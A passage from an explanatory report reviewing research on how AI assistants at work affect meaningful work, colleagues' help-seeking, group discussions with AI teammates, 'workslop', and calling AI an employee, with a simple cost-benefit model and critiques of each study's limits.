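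All of this evidence is about industrial robots. Brookings' *Robots make your work less meaningful*, the researchers' summary for general readers, says it is unclear whether the findings will hold for newer technology. A welding robot takes over routine physical work, whereas a chatbot drafts, explains and advises, and the worker can often choose when to use it.

### AI exposure and well-being

*Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, Konig and Stella, 2025) examined how workers' well-being changed as AI spread in Germany, comparing people in occupations more and less exposed to it. The two groups had followed similar trends before AI became widely available, which makes it more plausible that they would have continued to do so without it. The study found no sizeable harm to well-being or mental health. Health improved slightly in the more exposed occupations, possibly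 because the work became less physically demanding.

However, *AI and workers' wellbeing* (Giuntella, Stella and König, 2025), a column about the same research, reports signs of declining life and job satisfaction when the analysis relied on workers' own accounts of using AI tools.

Occupational exposure and direct use measure different things. An exposure score counts every translator as affected, including one who has never opened a translation program. Individual workers can't change their score by deciding to use AI, so comparing scores is less distorted by differences between people who adopt AI and those who don't. But it also mixes users with non-users, which may hide an effect on the users. Measuring direct use identifies the users but makes it harder to tell whether AI caused any difference, since workers who are already overloaded and dissatisfied may be the ones who turn to it.

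Other surveys disagree about the direction of the link between AI use and well-being. *AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) found no link in Finland between how intensively people used AI and their job satisfaction. People who worked with AI were more engaged, especially if it was essential to their job, though enthusiastic workers may also be quicker to adopt it. In *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress*, a survey of employed US adults, people who used AI for more tasks were slightly more satisfied with their lives. Using AI for one standard deviation more tasks went with about 0.1 standard deviations more satisfaction.

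*Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, which draws on a survey of more than 8,000 employees in the European Union, found a weak link in the other direction. Its measure of exposure included software that allocates work and tracks employees. Being monitored by an algorithm is very different from asking one for help, so the disagreement between the two surveys isn't surprising.

None of these studies measured meaningful work directly, and satisfaction is an imperfect guide to it.

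### Why surveys find little and experiments find losses

The simplest reason is that AI still takes up little of the working week. In the European countries for which Nikolova and colleagues cite figures, generative AI accounted for 1.5 to 2.8% of working hours in early 2026, compared with 5.2% in the United States. If AI lowered the meaning of those American hours by half a standard deviation, a large effect, and left all other hours unchanged, the average across all working time would fall by only about 0.03 standard deviations. An experiment, by contrast, measures people's reactions during or just after a task that involves AI.

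Small effects are also hard to detect in surveys when few respondents use the technology. Only 585 of the 5,713 Finns who answered the question about AI worked with it themselves in 2023. By a rough calculation, a simple comparison of users with everyone else would miss a true difference of 0.07 standard deviations, the size of the AI label's effect on meaning, nearly two times out of three. The Finnish result is therefore good evidence against a large effect on job satisfaction, but not against a small one.

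Gains and losses can also cancel out. A survey of the hospital pharmacy might have found no average change, even though the robot had improved the pharmacists' work and made their assistants' work worse. Surveys of workers also miss anyone who disliked the new arrangement enough to stop working altogether.

Experiments have the opposite bias in one respect. The researchers decide which task the AI takes, and they often choose a creative one because they expect a loss there. Workers who can choose will usually hand over the tasks they like least. That may protect meaning in many jobs today, but employers decide whether workers have that choice. A copywriter might choose to use AI for invoices, but her manager might decide that AI will write the copy.

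## How AI replaces asking a colleague

Most workers can choose whether to ask a colleague or an AI assistant a question, and many now choose the assistant. MyIQ, which offers intelligence tests and cognitive training, surveyed more than 22,000 employees. FM Magazine reports that 74% of regular AI users said they now ask a chatbot things they would once have asked a colleague. About 59% of workers asked colleagues for second opinions less often, and 46% said they knew less about how their colleagues think and approach problems. MyIQ acknowledges that the survey does not establish that AI caused these changes.

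Researchers call asking a colleague for advice, feedback or help with a work problem "help-seeking". They were interested in it long before AI, because it seems to contribute to both good work and good relationships. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1986 study of Bell Labs, then one of the world's most innovative research laboratories. The lab's star performers stood out for building networks of colleagues with whom they exchanged ideas and help, although the researchers had expected them to stand out for being cleverer.

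### The help-seeker's dilemma

Asking for help has drawbacks. The accountant with a refund to record has to wait until the neighbour is off the phone and then explain the problem. Asking also means admitting to not knowing something, which may make the accountant look less competent, and the neighbour may expect a favour in return. The accountant has to weigh these drawbacks against the benefit of an answer, which psychologists call the help-seeker's dilemma.

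The social downsides of asking for help can make people wait, even when help is nearby. According to Chow and colleagues, an early study of workplace technology found that employees asked for help sooner when they had more anonymity. Another study found that a workplace's norms about helping had a greater effect on how readily people asked than the task or their self-esteem did.

For some people, though, being seen to ask is an advantage. Zhao's *AI changes how rookies seek help and adjust at work* describes a survey of more than 400 people who had been with their organisation for less than six months. Newcomers who wanted to stand out as competent were more likely to ask colleagues, which made their effort visible. Those who mainly wanted to avoid looking incompetent were more likely to ask AI. Help from AI let newcomers finish their work faster, while help from colleagues strengthened their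 social bonds and sense of belonging. The newcomers most afraid of being judged may therefore have missed out on these social benefits.

### How AI changes the choice

An AI assistant's main advantage is convenience. Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) includes a survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries. When asked why they turned to AI instead of a colleague, 42% mentioned its availability around the clock, 30% its speed and quality, and 28% its endless supply of ideas. Only 17% mentioned fear of human judgement, though some people may not want to admit it.

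Microsoft, which sells an AI assistant, takes these answers to suggest that people use AI to enhance what colleagues offer, not to replace it. That doesn't follow, since someone who asks AI because it is faster still hasn't asked the colleague.

Employees who ask AI can also keep their question private and do not owe anyone a favour. In research that Chow and colleagues review, Zhai and Qu found that asking AI instead of colleagues made employees feel more autonomous and less indebted, which led them to seek more help from AI later.

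The benefits are harder to compare. An AI assistant can draw on far more accounting knowledge than a colleague has, but it can't warn an accountant that a client disputes its refunds every spring unless someone has recorded that where it can find it. According to Recruiting News Network's *17% of employees who use AI at work do so to avoid*, Microsoft found that workers relied on AI more than on colleagues for finding information, analysing data, brainstorming and creative thinking.

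AI may also make asking a person more awkward. Once an AI assistant can answer most routine questions, a colleague may wonder why the person asking didn't try it first. Web search had a similar effect, and led to a joke website, "Let Me Google That For You", for people who asked things they could have looked up.

People who did try AI first may not want to say so. In an experiment described in Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, knowledge workers judging identical pieces of writing rated the writer as lazier, less principled and less worthy of recommendation when they learned that AI had helped. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites other research in which disclosing AI use made people seem less trustworthy and less competent.

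### A simple model of whom to ask

A little algebra shows what the asker's choice leaves out. Let *b_h* be the benefit a worker expects from asking a human colleague and *c_h* the cost, including any embarrassment and the favour owed. Let *b_a* and *c_a* be the benefit and cost of asking AI. The worker asks the colleague when

*b_h − c_h > b_a − c_a*

If AI's answer is just as good and costs almost nothing to get, the worker will ask AI.

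The exchange also has a value, *e*, for the helper and the rest of the team. It includes the helper's satisfaction at being needed and whatever the team learns, minus the time the helper loses, so it can be negative. A considerate worker will take some of *e* into account, for example by leaving a busy colleague alone, but probably not all of it. Economists call the part the worker ignores an externality. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) applies the idea to a related problem, in which demonstrating a machine makes human work less meaningful even before the machine replaces anyone.

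If the worker ignores *e* completely, the choice still follows the first formula. But asking the colleague is best for everyone taken together when

*b_h − c_h + e > b_a − c_a*

Suppose the accountant has two questions, one about a spreadsheet formula and one about a refund for the difficult client. The numbers below are invented and are all in minutes of working time, with feelings converted into equivalent minutes.

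| Illustrative values (minutes) | Spreadsheet formula | Difficult client's refund |
|---|---|---|
| Asker's gain from the colleague (*b_h − c_h*) | 10 − 7 = 3 | 15 − 7 = 8 |
| Asker's gain from AI (*b_a − c_a*) | 10 − 1 = 9 | 15 − 2 = 13 |
| Value to the helper and team (*e*) | −4 | 8 |
| Everyone's gain from asking the colleague | −1 | 16 |
| Everyone's gain from asking AI | 9 | 13 |

The accountant asks AI both times. This is best for everyone with the formula, because the neighbour would have lost five minutes and got only one minute's worth of satisfaction from helping. With the refund, asking AI is best only for the accountant. The neighbour would again have lost five minutes, but would have enjoyed being consulted (worth three minutes) and learned that someone else was now handling the client, which would have saved ten minutes of duplicated work. By asking AI, the accountant gains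 five minutes and the others miss out on a net eight.

The accountant may also underestimate *b_h*, because people can't anticipate a warning they don't know they need. Smashing Magazine's *The "Bug-Free" Workforce* (2026) gives the example of a "quick question" that reveals a fundamental misunderstanding between colleagues. People also consistently underestimate how much they will enjoy a conversation, according to researchers quoted in Werdmuller's *AI can weaken relationships between people* (2026).

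A better AI system could make the accountant's choice the right one. If the gain from AI in the refund case rose from 13 to 17 minutes and *e* stayed the same, asking AI would be best for everyone. But *e* may grow as conversations become rarer. Colleagues who talk every day lose little when one of them skips a question, while skipping a conversation could end the relationship if they speak only once a month. A worker who decides one question at a time may never notice that *e* has grown.

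A worker who passes on an AI's answer unchecked saves time partly by making more work for a colleague. In a survey cited by Choudhuri and colleagues, 38% of US desk workers said they had received "workslop", AI-generated work that looks polished but leaves the recipient to sort it out. Recipients estimated that they spent 3.4 hours a month dealing with it.

### An experiment on help-seeking after AI use

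Chow and colleagues tested whether people who have used AI for a task are less inclined to consult a colleague about it afterwards. In their vignette experiment, published in November 2026, 248 US knowledge workers made 2,444 usable judgements. Each person read ten scenarios about preparing part of a presentation due that day, while a colleague such as "Sam" worked on another part. There were four possible tasks:

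- checking whether one's own view of a past project was reasonable, which the researchers call assurance
- brainstorming ideas for new products
- improving a draft
- searching for competitors' recent products.

Most people's sets had eight scenarios with an AI assistant and two in which the person worked alone without one. The comparison is therefore between working with AI and working unaided, and nobody in the scenarios had asked Sam for help yet. The AI scenarios also varied in whether the assistant helped with the task or did it for the person, whether it had access to company information, and whether the person used it privately or in a workspace the team could see.

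After each scenario, participants rated how much they would value, seek and use Sam's feedback, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was their help-seeking score. A connection score combined how comfortable they would be involving Sam and whether they would rather work without Sam, with the second answer scored in reverse.

Using AI lowered help-seeking by 0.24 points and connection by 0.25 points. Allowing for sampling error, the fall in help-seeking could plausibly be between about 0.17 and 0.31 points. The 0.24-point fall is about a third of a standard deviation, based on how much each person's own answers varied in a pilot study. The effect on help-seeking depended on the task.

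| Task | Change in help-seeking with AI (5-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Brainstorming | −0.41 |
| Improving a draft | −0.26 |
| Checking one's own view | −0.17 (not significant) |
| Searching for facts | −0.12 (not significant) |

Fact search had the lowest help-seeking scores overall, and participants said that talking to coworkers would not change the outcome much. People probably lose little by asking AI these questions instead of a colleague, as in the spreadsheet case. Checking one's own view had the highest scores. One participant wanted confirmation from a colleague who had been through the same project, because AI could not fully provide it.

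The result for brainstorming is more worrying, because help-seeking fell most for this task and the uncounted benefit of involving a colleague is probably large. A colleague who joins in may contribute something unexpected and will find out what the other person is planning. That is true even if AI produces better ideas than coworkers would, as one participant trusted it to do. It is also much harder to tell whether a list of ideas is good enough than whether a list of competitors' products answers the question.

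### Private and visible AI use

Whether colleagues could see the AI conversation mattered more than any other feature of the AI scenarios. Help-seeking was 0.31 points lower and connection was 0.34 points lower when people used AI privately than when they used it in the shared workspace.

Because about half of the AI scenarios were private, a rough calculation from these figures suggests that private AI use lowered help-seeking by about 0.39 points compared with working unaided, and visible use lowered it by about 0.09. Most of the overall drop therefore came from private use, which is how people in many organisations mainly use AI.

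Participants gave reasons that fit the help-seeker's dilemma. Sam could see what they were working on, so they could ask for help, as one put it, "without me having to explain it from scratch". The conversation also proved that they had already tried to solve the problem themselves. In the model, this visibility makes it easier to ask a colleague.

Part of this advantage comes from the scenarios' design. Participants in the shared workspace had already revealed their problem to the team, so they didn't have to decide whether to admit to it. Real workers might avoid a shared workspace because it would reveal their problems. The experiment also didn't test unaided work that the team could see, which might have raised help-seeking just as much.

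It made no detectable difference whether AI assisted with the task or did all of it. Chow and colleagues suggest that how much of the work the AI did hardly matters once people feel they have enough help. People who do more of a task themselves may therefore protect their sense of ownership without becoming more likely to talk to a colleague. An assistant with access to company information had about the same effect as a general one.

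The researchers describe non-managers' relationships as more vulnerable, because non-managers scored 0.50 points lower than managers on help-seeking in the AI scenarios. But that comparison left out the scenarios without AI, so non-managers may be less inclined to consult colleagues whether or not they have AI. Only 21 participants were managers.

### How reliable the results are

As in other vignette experiments, the scores measure what people expected to do rather than what they did. Participants spent a median of 37 seconds on each scenario. They may also have guessed what the researchers were interested in, since icons and highlighting drew attention to the differences between scenarios.

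Everyone in the sample used AI at work at least a few times a week, and the researchers excluded people who distrusted it. More sceptical workers would probably check AI answers with a colleague more often, so the average effect across all office workers could be smaller.

The order of the scenarios is another problem. The first one never involved AI, and people may answer differently before they get used to the questions. Scores drifted down by 0.009 points per scenario, but a steady drift of that size would account for only about 0.02 points of the gap, and the researchers adjusted for it. That adjustment would not remove an effect specific to the first scenario. First scenarios made up about half of the judgements without AI, so their scores would have to be inflated by nearly half a point to explain the whole result. That seems unlikely, and a first-scenario effect couldn't explain the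 difference between private and visible use, because both involved AI.

The experiment may understate displacement in one respect. Its participants had never planned to ask Sam before starting the task, so the scores don't count questions that AI answered in a colleague's place. They measure only the further displacement that occurs when someone who has used AI feels less need for a colleague's opinion of the result.

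### The BetterUp and Stanford survey

Surveys give a rough idea of how often workers turn to AI instead of a colleague. The coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed just over 1,000 full-time US desk workers in more than 20 industries and published the results in Harvard Business Review in October 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026), 83% said that AI took the place of a teammate when they needed quick information, and 37% said the same of a routine conversation or check-in.

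Only 20% said they habitually went to AI instead of colleagues, yet 49% said their teammates came to them less often because they asked AI first. Both can be true, since someone can ask colleagues less often without habitually going to AI instead. But the 49% were guessing at their teammates' reasons. A teammate might ask less often because they now work from home or have learned the job.

Werdmuller also reports that, in the survey, trust and coordination were at least 20% lower when people asked AI instead of colleagues. Werdmuller attributes the difference to AI, but people who already distrust their colleagues also have good reason to ask AI instead. Chow and colleagues' experiment makes it more plausible that AI use is part of the cause, but it measured willingness to involve a colleague, not trust built up over months.

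SmarterArticles reports that 71% of daily AI users rated their team as highly specialised, compared with 56% of infrequent users. The researchers think daily users get a false impression of specialisation from working with a tool that seems to know everything. The difference could also arise because specialised teams use AI more.

### The colleague who is no longer asked

When people ask AI instead of a colleague, the colleague can lose something too, though research on help-seeking is mostly about the person with the question. Zach Mercurio, who researches leadership, interviewed a manager at a building materials company about what had changed since AI became widespread. "No one really asks me anything anymore," the manager said, as quoted by SmarterArticles. People asked Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and the manager sometimes wondered, "What's my point?"

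The manager was missing a sense of mattering. The sociologists Morris Rosenberg and Bonnie McCullough studied mattering among adolescents and in 1981 divided it into three parts: the sense that others pay attention to us, regard us as important and depend on us. A colleague's question can show all three, because the person asking has noticed what we know, values it and needs it.

The psychologist Isaac Prilleltensky describes mattering as a combination of feeling valued and adding value. This is different from being good at a job or absorbed in it. The accountant's neighbour may handle refunds as well as ever, and enjoy it, but have fewer signs that anyone else values this knowledge. AI can separate adding value from feeling valued. If the office assistant draws its answers from notes that the neighbour wrote, the neighbour is helping more people than before without being thanked for it.

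The evidence that this is happening widely is weak. *The case for conditions* (BetterUp, 2026) tracks more than 92,200 BetterUp members between 2024 and 2026 and calls mattering one of its fastest-declining measures. However, the axis of its chart covers only about two points, from 48 to 50. The members are also not a random sample of workers, and many other things changed over those two years, including fears of job cuts. BetterUp sells coaching to employers, so it has an interest in finding such a problem.

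It probably also matters which questions people stop asking colleagues. Zhao suggests that mentors may be glad to leave routine questions to AI but feel undervalued when people take more complex ones to it as well. Few people feel needed when they are asked where to find the holiday form, so the manager's complaint makes more sense if the lost questions called for judgement or experience.

### Relief for overloaded experts

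Some people would be glad if colleagues stopped asking them questions. Microsoft calculates from its software data that meetings, emails and messages interrupt employees every two minutes during the working day. Many of these interruptions are not requests for help, so an AI assistant would not prevent them all. But too many demands for help and cooperation can cause exhaustion, which researchers call collaborative overload.

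In *AI can weaken relationships between people*, Stephen Downes (2026), who writes about online learning, recalls a manager suggesting that a colleague help him with some coding. The colleague replied, "Just use Claude." Downes suggests, only partly joking, that colleagues worried about AI should try being better colleagues. He also points out that people have their own projects and don't always have the time or inclination to help with someone else's.

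The model allows for this. When a helper is overloaded, *e* is negative, and sending the question to AI benefits both people. Trying to preserve every request for help would be a mistake, and Chow and colleagues don't recommend it. They suggest directing requests towards situations where a person has something distinctive to offer.

But AI may also reduce interruptions for people who had few to begin with. Suppose a company's tax expert gets 30 questions a week and the colleague at the next desk gets three. If AI takes two thirds of each person's questions, the expert still gets ten, which may be a great improvement, while the colleague gets one. The average number of interruptions has fallen, but the colleague has almost no reason left to talk to anyone.

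Experts may also lose interesting questions, even if AI answers only the easy ones. A newcomer who has asked someone a few small questions knows whether that person is patient and what they are good at. Without those conversations, the newcomer may be less willing to bring the expert a difficult problem.

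## How AI changes the conversations colleagues still have

In offices where AI answers many of their questions, colleagues still meet to discuss difficult clients and send each other messages and drafts. But an AI system may now take part in the meetings or write some of the messages. Colleagues may be in contact as often as before, yet respond to each other less or trust each other less.

### An AI teammate in a group discussion

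In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026), Nia Nixon, an education researcher at the University of California, Irvine, and six colleagues examined what happens to a conversation between people when an AI teammate joins it. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes the paper in detail.

Eighty undergraduates worked in small groups over text chat. They had about 18 minutes to decide whether to send a rescue team to a climber stranded near a summit as a storm approached, and to justify their decision. Midway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings and set off without registering a route.

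Seventeen of the 33 groups consisted of three students. In the other 16, two students worked with an AI teammate called "Clever Lamarr", which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model. It was instructed to behave like a peer, without the "happy to help" manner of a chatbot.

The researchers used the chat logs to measure how each person's messages related to everyone else's. "Responsivity" is how much someone responds to teammates, and "social impact" is how much teammates respond to that person. A survey measured belonging, meaning how valued, accepted and connected the students felt.

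| Average for students | Groups with AI | All-human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Responsivity | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| Social impact | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| Belonging | 4.58 | 5.27 |

Students in the AI groups responded to each other about a third less. The gap in belonging was borderline statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. These students also gave lower ratings for how equally the group shared voice and influence, a clearly significant result.

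Lamarr, the AI, talked the most in all 16 of its groups, but its messages contained less new information and less substance than the students' messages did. They still influenced the discussion about as much as a student's did. The students' messages were as informative as those in all-human groups, but they got less of a response from the other human. The researchers call the AI a potential "relational displacer", meaning that attention within a conversation can go to the AI instead of to another person.

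Students felt less valued in groups where Lamarr took up more of the conversation. The correlation was strong (−0.52), but with only 16 groups, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.03 to −0.81. The researchers also didn't control how much Lamarr talked, so students who felt unwelcome for some other reason may have gone quiet and left it a larger share of the conversation.

### What a short student task can show

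The main weakness of the design is that the AI groups had two humans and the others had three. A student in an all-human group had two people to respond to instead of one, so part of the gap might have appeared even if Lamarr had stayed silent. But group size doesn't easily explain the whole gap, because students in the AI groups contributed less even though they had more room to talk with one fewer human in the chat. Including pairs of students without an AI would have helped show how much of the gap came from group size.

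There was also no group in which a person talked as much as Lamarr and added as little. Experience with such colleagues suggests that the harm isn't specific to machines.

Scott Graffius, a teamwork consultant, argues in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (2026) that the results describe one badly configured AI teammate, not AI teammates in general. He points out that the settings limited Lamarr to 50 tokens per message, only a few dozen words. Group members had just met and had no leader or agreed roles, and the AI groups included only three men.

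Larger models can be much better at teamwork. On a benchmark described in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 82.2, while Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the cheapest models tested, scored 51.7. A better model might add more to the discussion and stop at the right time, but it could also attract more of the attention that people would otherwise give each other. In the meeting videos that Ghosh and colleagues used, the AI speaker damaged the team lead's position most when its unrequested advice was good.

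An AI teammate doesn't always make people talk less. In the experiment reported in *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025), people in all-human groups sent a median of 10 messages, compared with 12 alongside a supportive AI and 11 alongside one that argued. The differences were not significant, and people shared the conversation about equally in every kind of group. However, these figures count messages, and people can send just as many while responding to each other less.

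Eighteen minutes is also too short to show whether people adapt. Nixon's team found no sign that the gap between AI groups and all-human groups grew or shrank during the task, and they describe the negative social effect as immediate. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) began to study what happens after several weeks, using 17 student teams. Each team held weekly chats of about ten minutes with an AI teammate that sent around 30% of the messages. In some teams, the AI questioned ideas when everyone agreed too quickly, and in others it encouraged quiet members to contribute.

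Students rated the encouraging version as less helpful in every session, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". Yet the teams that worked with it rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams did at first, but higher by the end. The AI may have made people more engaged, as its designers intended. The teams may also have bonded over how irritating it was, since those that found it least helpful improved the most.

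Every team in this study had an AI teammate, so the study can't show whether the social downside fades with time. It does show that results from a first session don't always predict those from the fifth.

### AI teammates that people did not notice

People may treat an AI teammate differently because they know it is a machine. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) studied how AI teammates influence people who don't know they are working with AI. They told 905 online participants only that they were taking part in a collaboration activity. Everyone joined a three-member text chat under the name Kevin, Stuart or Bob. About 280 participants had two human teammates, about 360 had one human and one AI teammate, and the remaining 266 had two AI teammates.

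The groups spent ten minutes on a survival exercise, an ethical dilemma or a piece of creative writing. The researchers gave each AI either a supportive persona, which encouraged people and looked for agreement, or a contrarian one, which questioned and dissented. Participants were poor at telling which teammates were AI.

Contrarian AI teammates lowered discussion quality and psychological safety, the feeling that it is safe to speak up or admit a mistake in front of the group. Supportive ones improved discussion quality and left psychological safety unchanged. These effects remained after the researchers accounted for how well each person could spot an AI.

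Beliefs about machines therefore can't explain much of the result. The AI's manner affected people the way a human's might, and an argumentative human stranger might have done just as much harm. This makes an AI teammate's persona an important choice for an employer, because it can also change how safe people feel with the humans in the group.

The result also makes it less likely that an AI teammate's mere presence harms a conversation. Lamarr's groups may have suffered mainly because Lamarr talked a lot but contributed little. But Yan and colleagues measured how people felt and how good the discussion was, not how much the humans responded to each other, so a supportive AI could improve a discussion while still drawing people's attention away from each other.

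### How people talk to an AI partner

Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, compared conversations with human and AI partners on a much larger scale. In October 2024, they randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The pairs had 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as they could for a think tank's annual report. Both partners could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human until the end, but about 95% of those working with an AI realised it.

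| Measure | Difference with an AI partner |
|---|---|
| Messages sent per person | +56% |
| Share of messages about the task | +9 percentage points |
| Share of social and emotional messages | −11 percentage points |
| Direct edits to the text | −73% |
| Advertisements per person | +50% |
| Quality of the text (7-point scale) | +0.32 |
| Quality of the images (7-point scale) | −0.14 |

People working with an AI gave more instructions and did less of the writing themselves than people working with each other. A typical message asked the AI to generate an image of a professional-looking person at a desk. Human partners were more likely to apologise for going to get coffee or to debate whether blue or green would look better.

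People with an AI partner sent a smaller share of social messages, but probably not fewer of them. They sent so many more messages overall that a rough calculation suggests they sent the AI about a quarter more social and emotional messages than others sent a human partner. The "emotional" category included attitudes towards the task, so a message praising the AI's headline would presumably count. People were still friendly when they worked with an AI, but no colleague benefited from it.

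Two people working together still made about a third more advertisements in total than one person with an AI, but fewer per person. The AI pairs' advertisements were also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran a sample of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them almost five million times. The two kinds of team did about equally well, probably in part because the AI pairs' better text made up for their worse images.

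Among the human pairs, each person made about 0.4 more advertisements, on top of an average of nearly four, when the social and emotional share of messages was ten percentage points higher. In the AI pairs, a higher share went with lower-quality advertisements. Ju and Aral didn't assign people to chat more or less, and partners who work well together may simply chat more. Still, these results don't support the view that chat between colleagues is only lost time.

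These participants were strangers recruited online, unlike the professionals in the Procter & Gamble experiment. Each AI pair also had only one human, so the study shows how people talk to AI, not how they talk to colleagues afterwards. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two randomised experiments in which exposure to AI affected how people deal with each other, including the words they share, what they pay attention to together and how united they feel. Someone who gives an AI agent curt instructions all morning might therefore be a little curter with a colleague in the afternoon, but neither study tested that directly.

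### Poorly checked work

AI can change the relationship between two colleagues even when only one of them uses it. If an accountant forwards an AI-written summary of a client's refunds to a colleague without reading it, the colleague has to sort out any mistakes and may start to question the accountant's other work.

The main evidence on this kind of "workslop" comes from a September 2025 survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers by BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab. Forty per cent had received some in the previous month. Just under half of it passed between colleagues at the same level, according to Fortune (2025). Eighteen per cent of respondents had received it from people who reported to them, and 16% from managers or others above them.

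The Decoder reports that 53% of the people surveyed were annoyed by what a colleague had sent them, 38% were confused and 22% were offended. About half considered the sender less creative, capable or reliable than before, and 42% trusted the sender less.

Recipients of workslop estimated that they spent nearly two hours dealing with each case, at a cost of $186 per person a month. For a company of 10,000 people, the survey's estimate is more than $9 million a year. That total makes sense only if the $186 applies just to the 40% who receive workslop, since applying it to everyone would give about $22 million.

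More importantly, AB Magazine quotes one of the researchers as saying that the sender's use of AI accounted for only about 20 minutes of those two hours. By that estimate, AI is responsible for about a sixth of the cost, or roughly $31 a month for each recipient.

The loss of trust needs the same comparison with work done without AI, which the survey doesn't provide. People also lose respect for a colleague who writes a careless report without AI. Recipients often can't be sure that AI was involved, and they may be readier to call something AI-generated if they already think poorly of the sender. The survey is good evidence that bad work damages relationships between colleagues, but weaker evidence that AI makes the damage worse. AI does clearly make it easier to produce pages that look finished.

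### Messages written with AI

People can be less satisfied with a conversation when they suspect the other person of using AI, even if the AI has improved the communication, according to research by Hohenstein and others (2023) cited by Yan and colleagues. An accountant who uses AI to soften a blunt email may therefore get on better with a colleague, but lose that benefit if the colleague starts to suspect AI was used.

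Such suspicion also affects people who write their own messages. In Ju and Aral's experiment, 43% of participants with a human partner believed the partner was an AI or weren't sure. The researchers had kept the partner's identity secret, which gave participants a reason to wonder, but colleagues who receive unusually polished messages may wonder too.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that colleagues send 100 thank-you notes and AI writes 30 of them. If 90% of the AI notes are polished, compared with 30% of the others, there will be 27 polished notes from AI and 21 from people. Someone who suspects AI wrote every polished note will be wrong about 21 of the 48, and will give less credit to the colleagues who took the most trouble over theirs.

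Part of a thank-you note's value is that somebody took the time to write it, and this matters for relatedness. Few people mind who wrote a reminder about parking. An employer worried about relationships should therefore care more about AI in messages of thanks, apology or criticism than in routine notices.

People are also harsher towards colleagues who are open about using AI. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), whom Choudhuri and colleagues cite, call this a "social evaluation penalty". Sloppy work could explain the penalty in the workslop survey, but not in the experiment Atlassian described, where everyone judged the same text.

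Workers who use AI can therefore disclose it and lose some respect, or hide it and risk suspicion. Hiding it also prevents a useful conversation, since a colleague who thinks an accountant wrote a summary unaided won't ask how to get AI to do the same. The penalty may shrink as AI use becomes ordinary, but if people are reacting to the lack of effort, it will probably last longest for personal messages.

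### Calling AI a teammate or an employee

Some employers try to make AI fit in by giving it a human role. In a vignette experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether the name alone makes any difference. About 150 of the 217 participants read about a working day with an AI system, described as either a tool or a teammate. The others read about a human assistant.

The description had almost no effect. On a scale from 1 for a tool to 100 for a teammate, people who read about a "teammate" rated the AI 31 on average, and people who read about a "tool" rated it 28. Cohesion didn't differ significantly between the two groups. With samples this small, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it gives no reason to think that calling an AI a teammate makes a team more cohesive.

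Cohesion correlated strongly (0.80) with personally seeing the AI as a teammate, but the two questionnaires measured nearly the same thing. One included the statement "The AI and I together form a social unit" and the other "I have a good relationship with the AI". Both concern closeness to the AI, so even a real effect would not show whether the humans in a team feel closer to each other.

A job title for an AI may have more effect when the organisation takes it seriously. For the Boston University study of "AI employees", *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom worked for organisations that list AI agents on their organisational charts. The researchers then gave managers 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors, and told them that the documents came from an AI tool, an AI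 employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex.

Across all the managers, the name made no significant difference. But it did for those whose organisations already had AI agents on the chart. Compared with managers who thought a tool had produced the documents, those who thought an AI employee had done so:

- caught 16% fewer errors, a fall of about 7 percentage points
- asked for an extra review 44% more often, a rise of 22 points
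- assigned about 9 points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI.

O'Donnell reports an 18% fall in errors caught without mentioning that it applied only to this group. The group was also small. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass reports 813 usable responses. If 23% of those came from organisations with AI on the chart, only about 60 managers in that group saw each version.

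The researchers had a plausible reason to expect a larger effect there, because a title means more where the organisation has made it official. But those organisations also tended to be larger, and their managers were more enthusiastic about AI, so the chart itself may not have caused the difference.

In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles explains the result by comparing AI to a spreadsheet. Someone who finds a mistake in a spreadsheet thinks, "I made a mistake", but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to believe that Steve had made it. One manager in the study described an AI agent called Kevin, whose errors led people to ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

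*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that after a moral failure, people who had worked with an AI rated their own responsibility higher than people who had worked with a human. The averages were 47.8 and 40.8, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. This could be consistent with Wiles and colleagues' main result, which compares two names for an AI rather than an AI partner with a human one. People may well take more of the blame when they work with a machine than with a person, and still take less of it when their employer calls the machine an employee.

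The extra reviews matter most for relationships at work. A manager who passes ALEX-3's budget to someone else for checking creates the same kind of contact between colleagues as workslop does, in which one person hands another a problem that the first could have handled. The title may also affect how secure people feel. One manager told the researchers that putting AI on the chart was a good way to make staff feel easily replaceable.

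## Loneliness and time spent with other people

When an accountant asks an AI assistant about a refund instead of asking a colleague, the accountant misses a conversation but finishes a few minutes sooner. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, set out two rival predictions about how this affects people's social lives. One is that AI saves people time, some of which they spend with each other. The other is that AI removes reasons to talk, so people have less contact even if they have more time.

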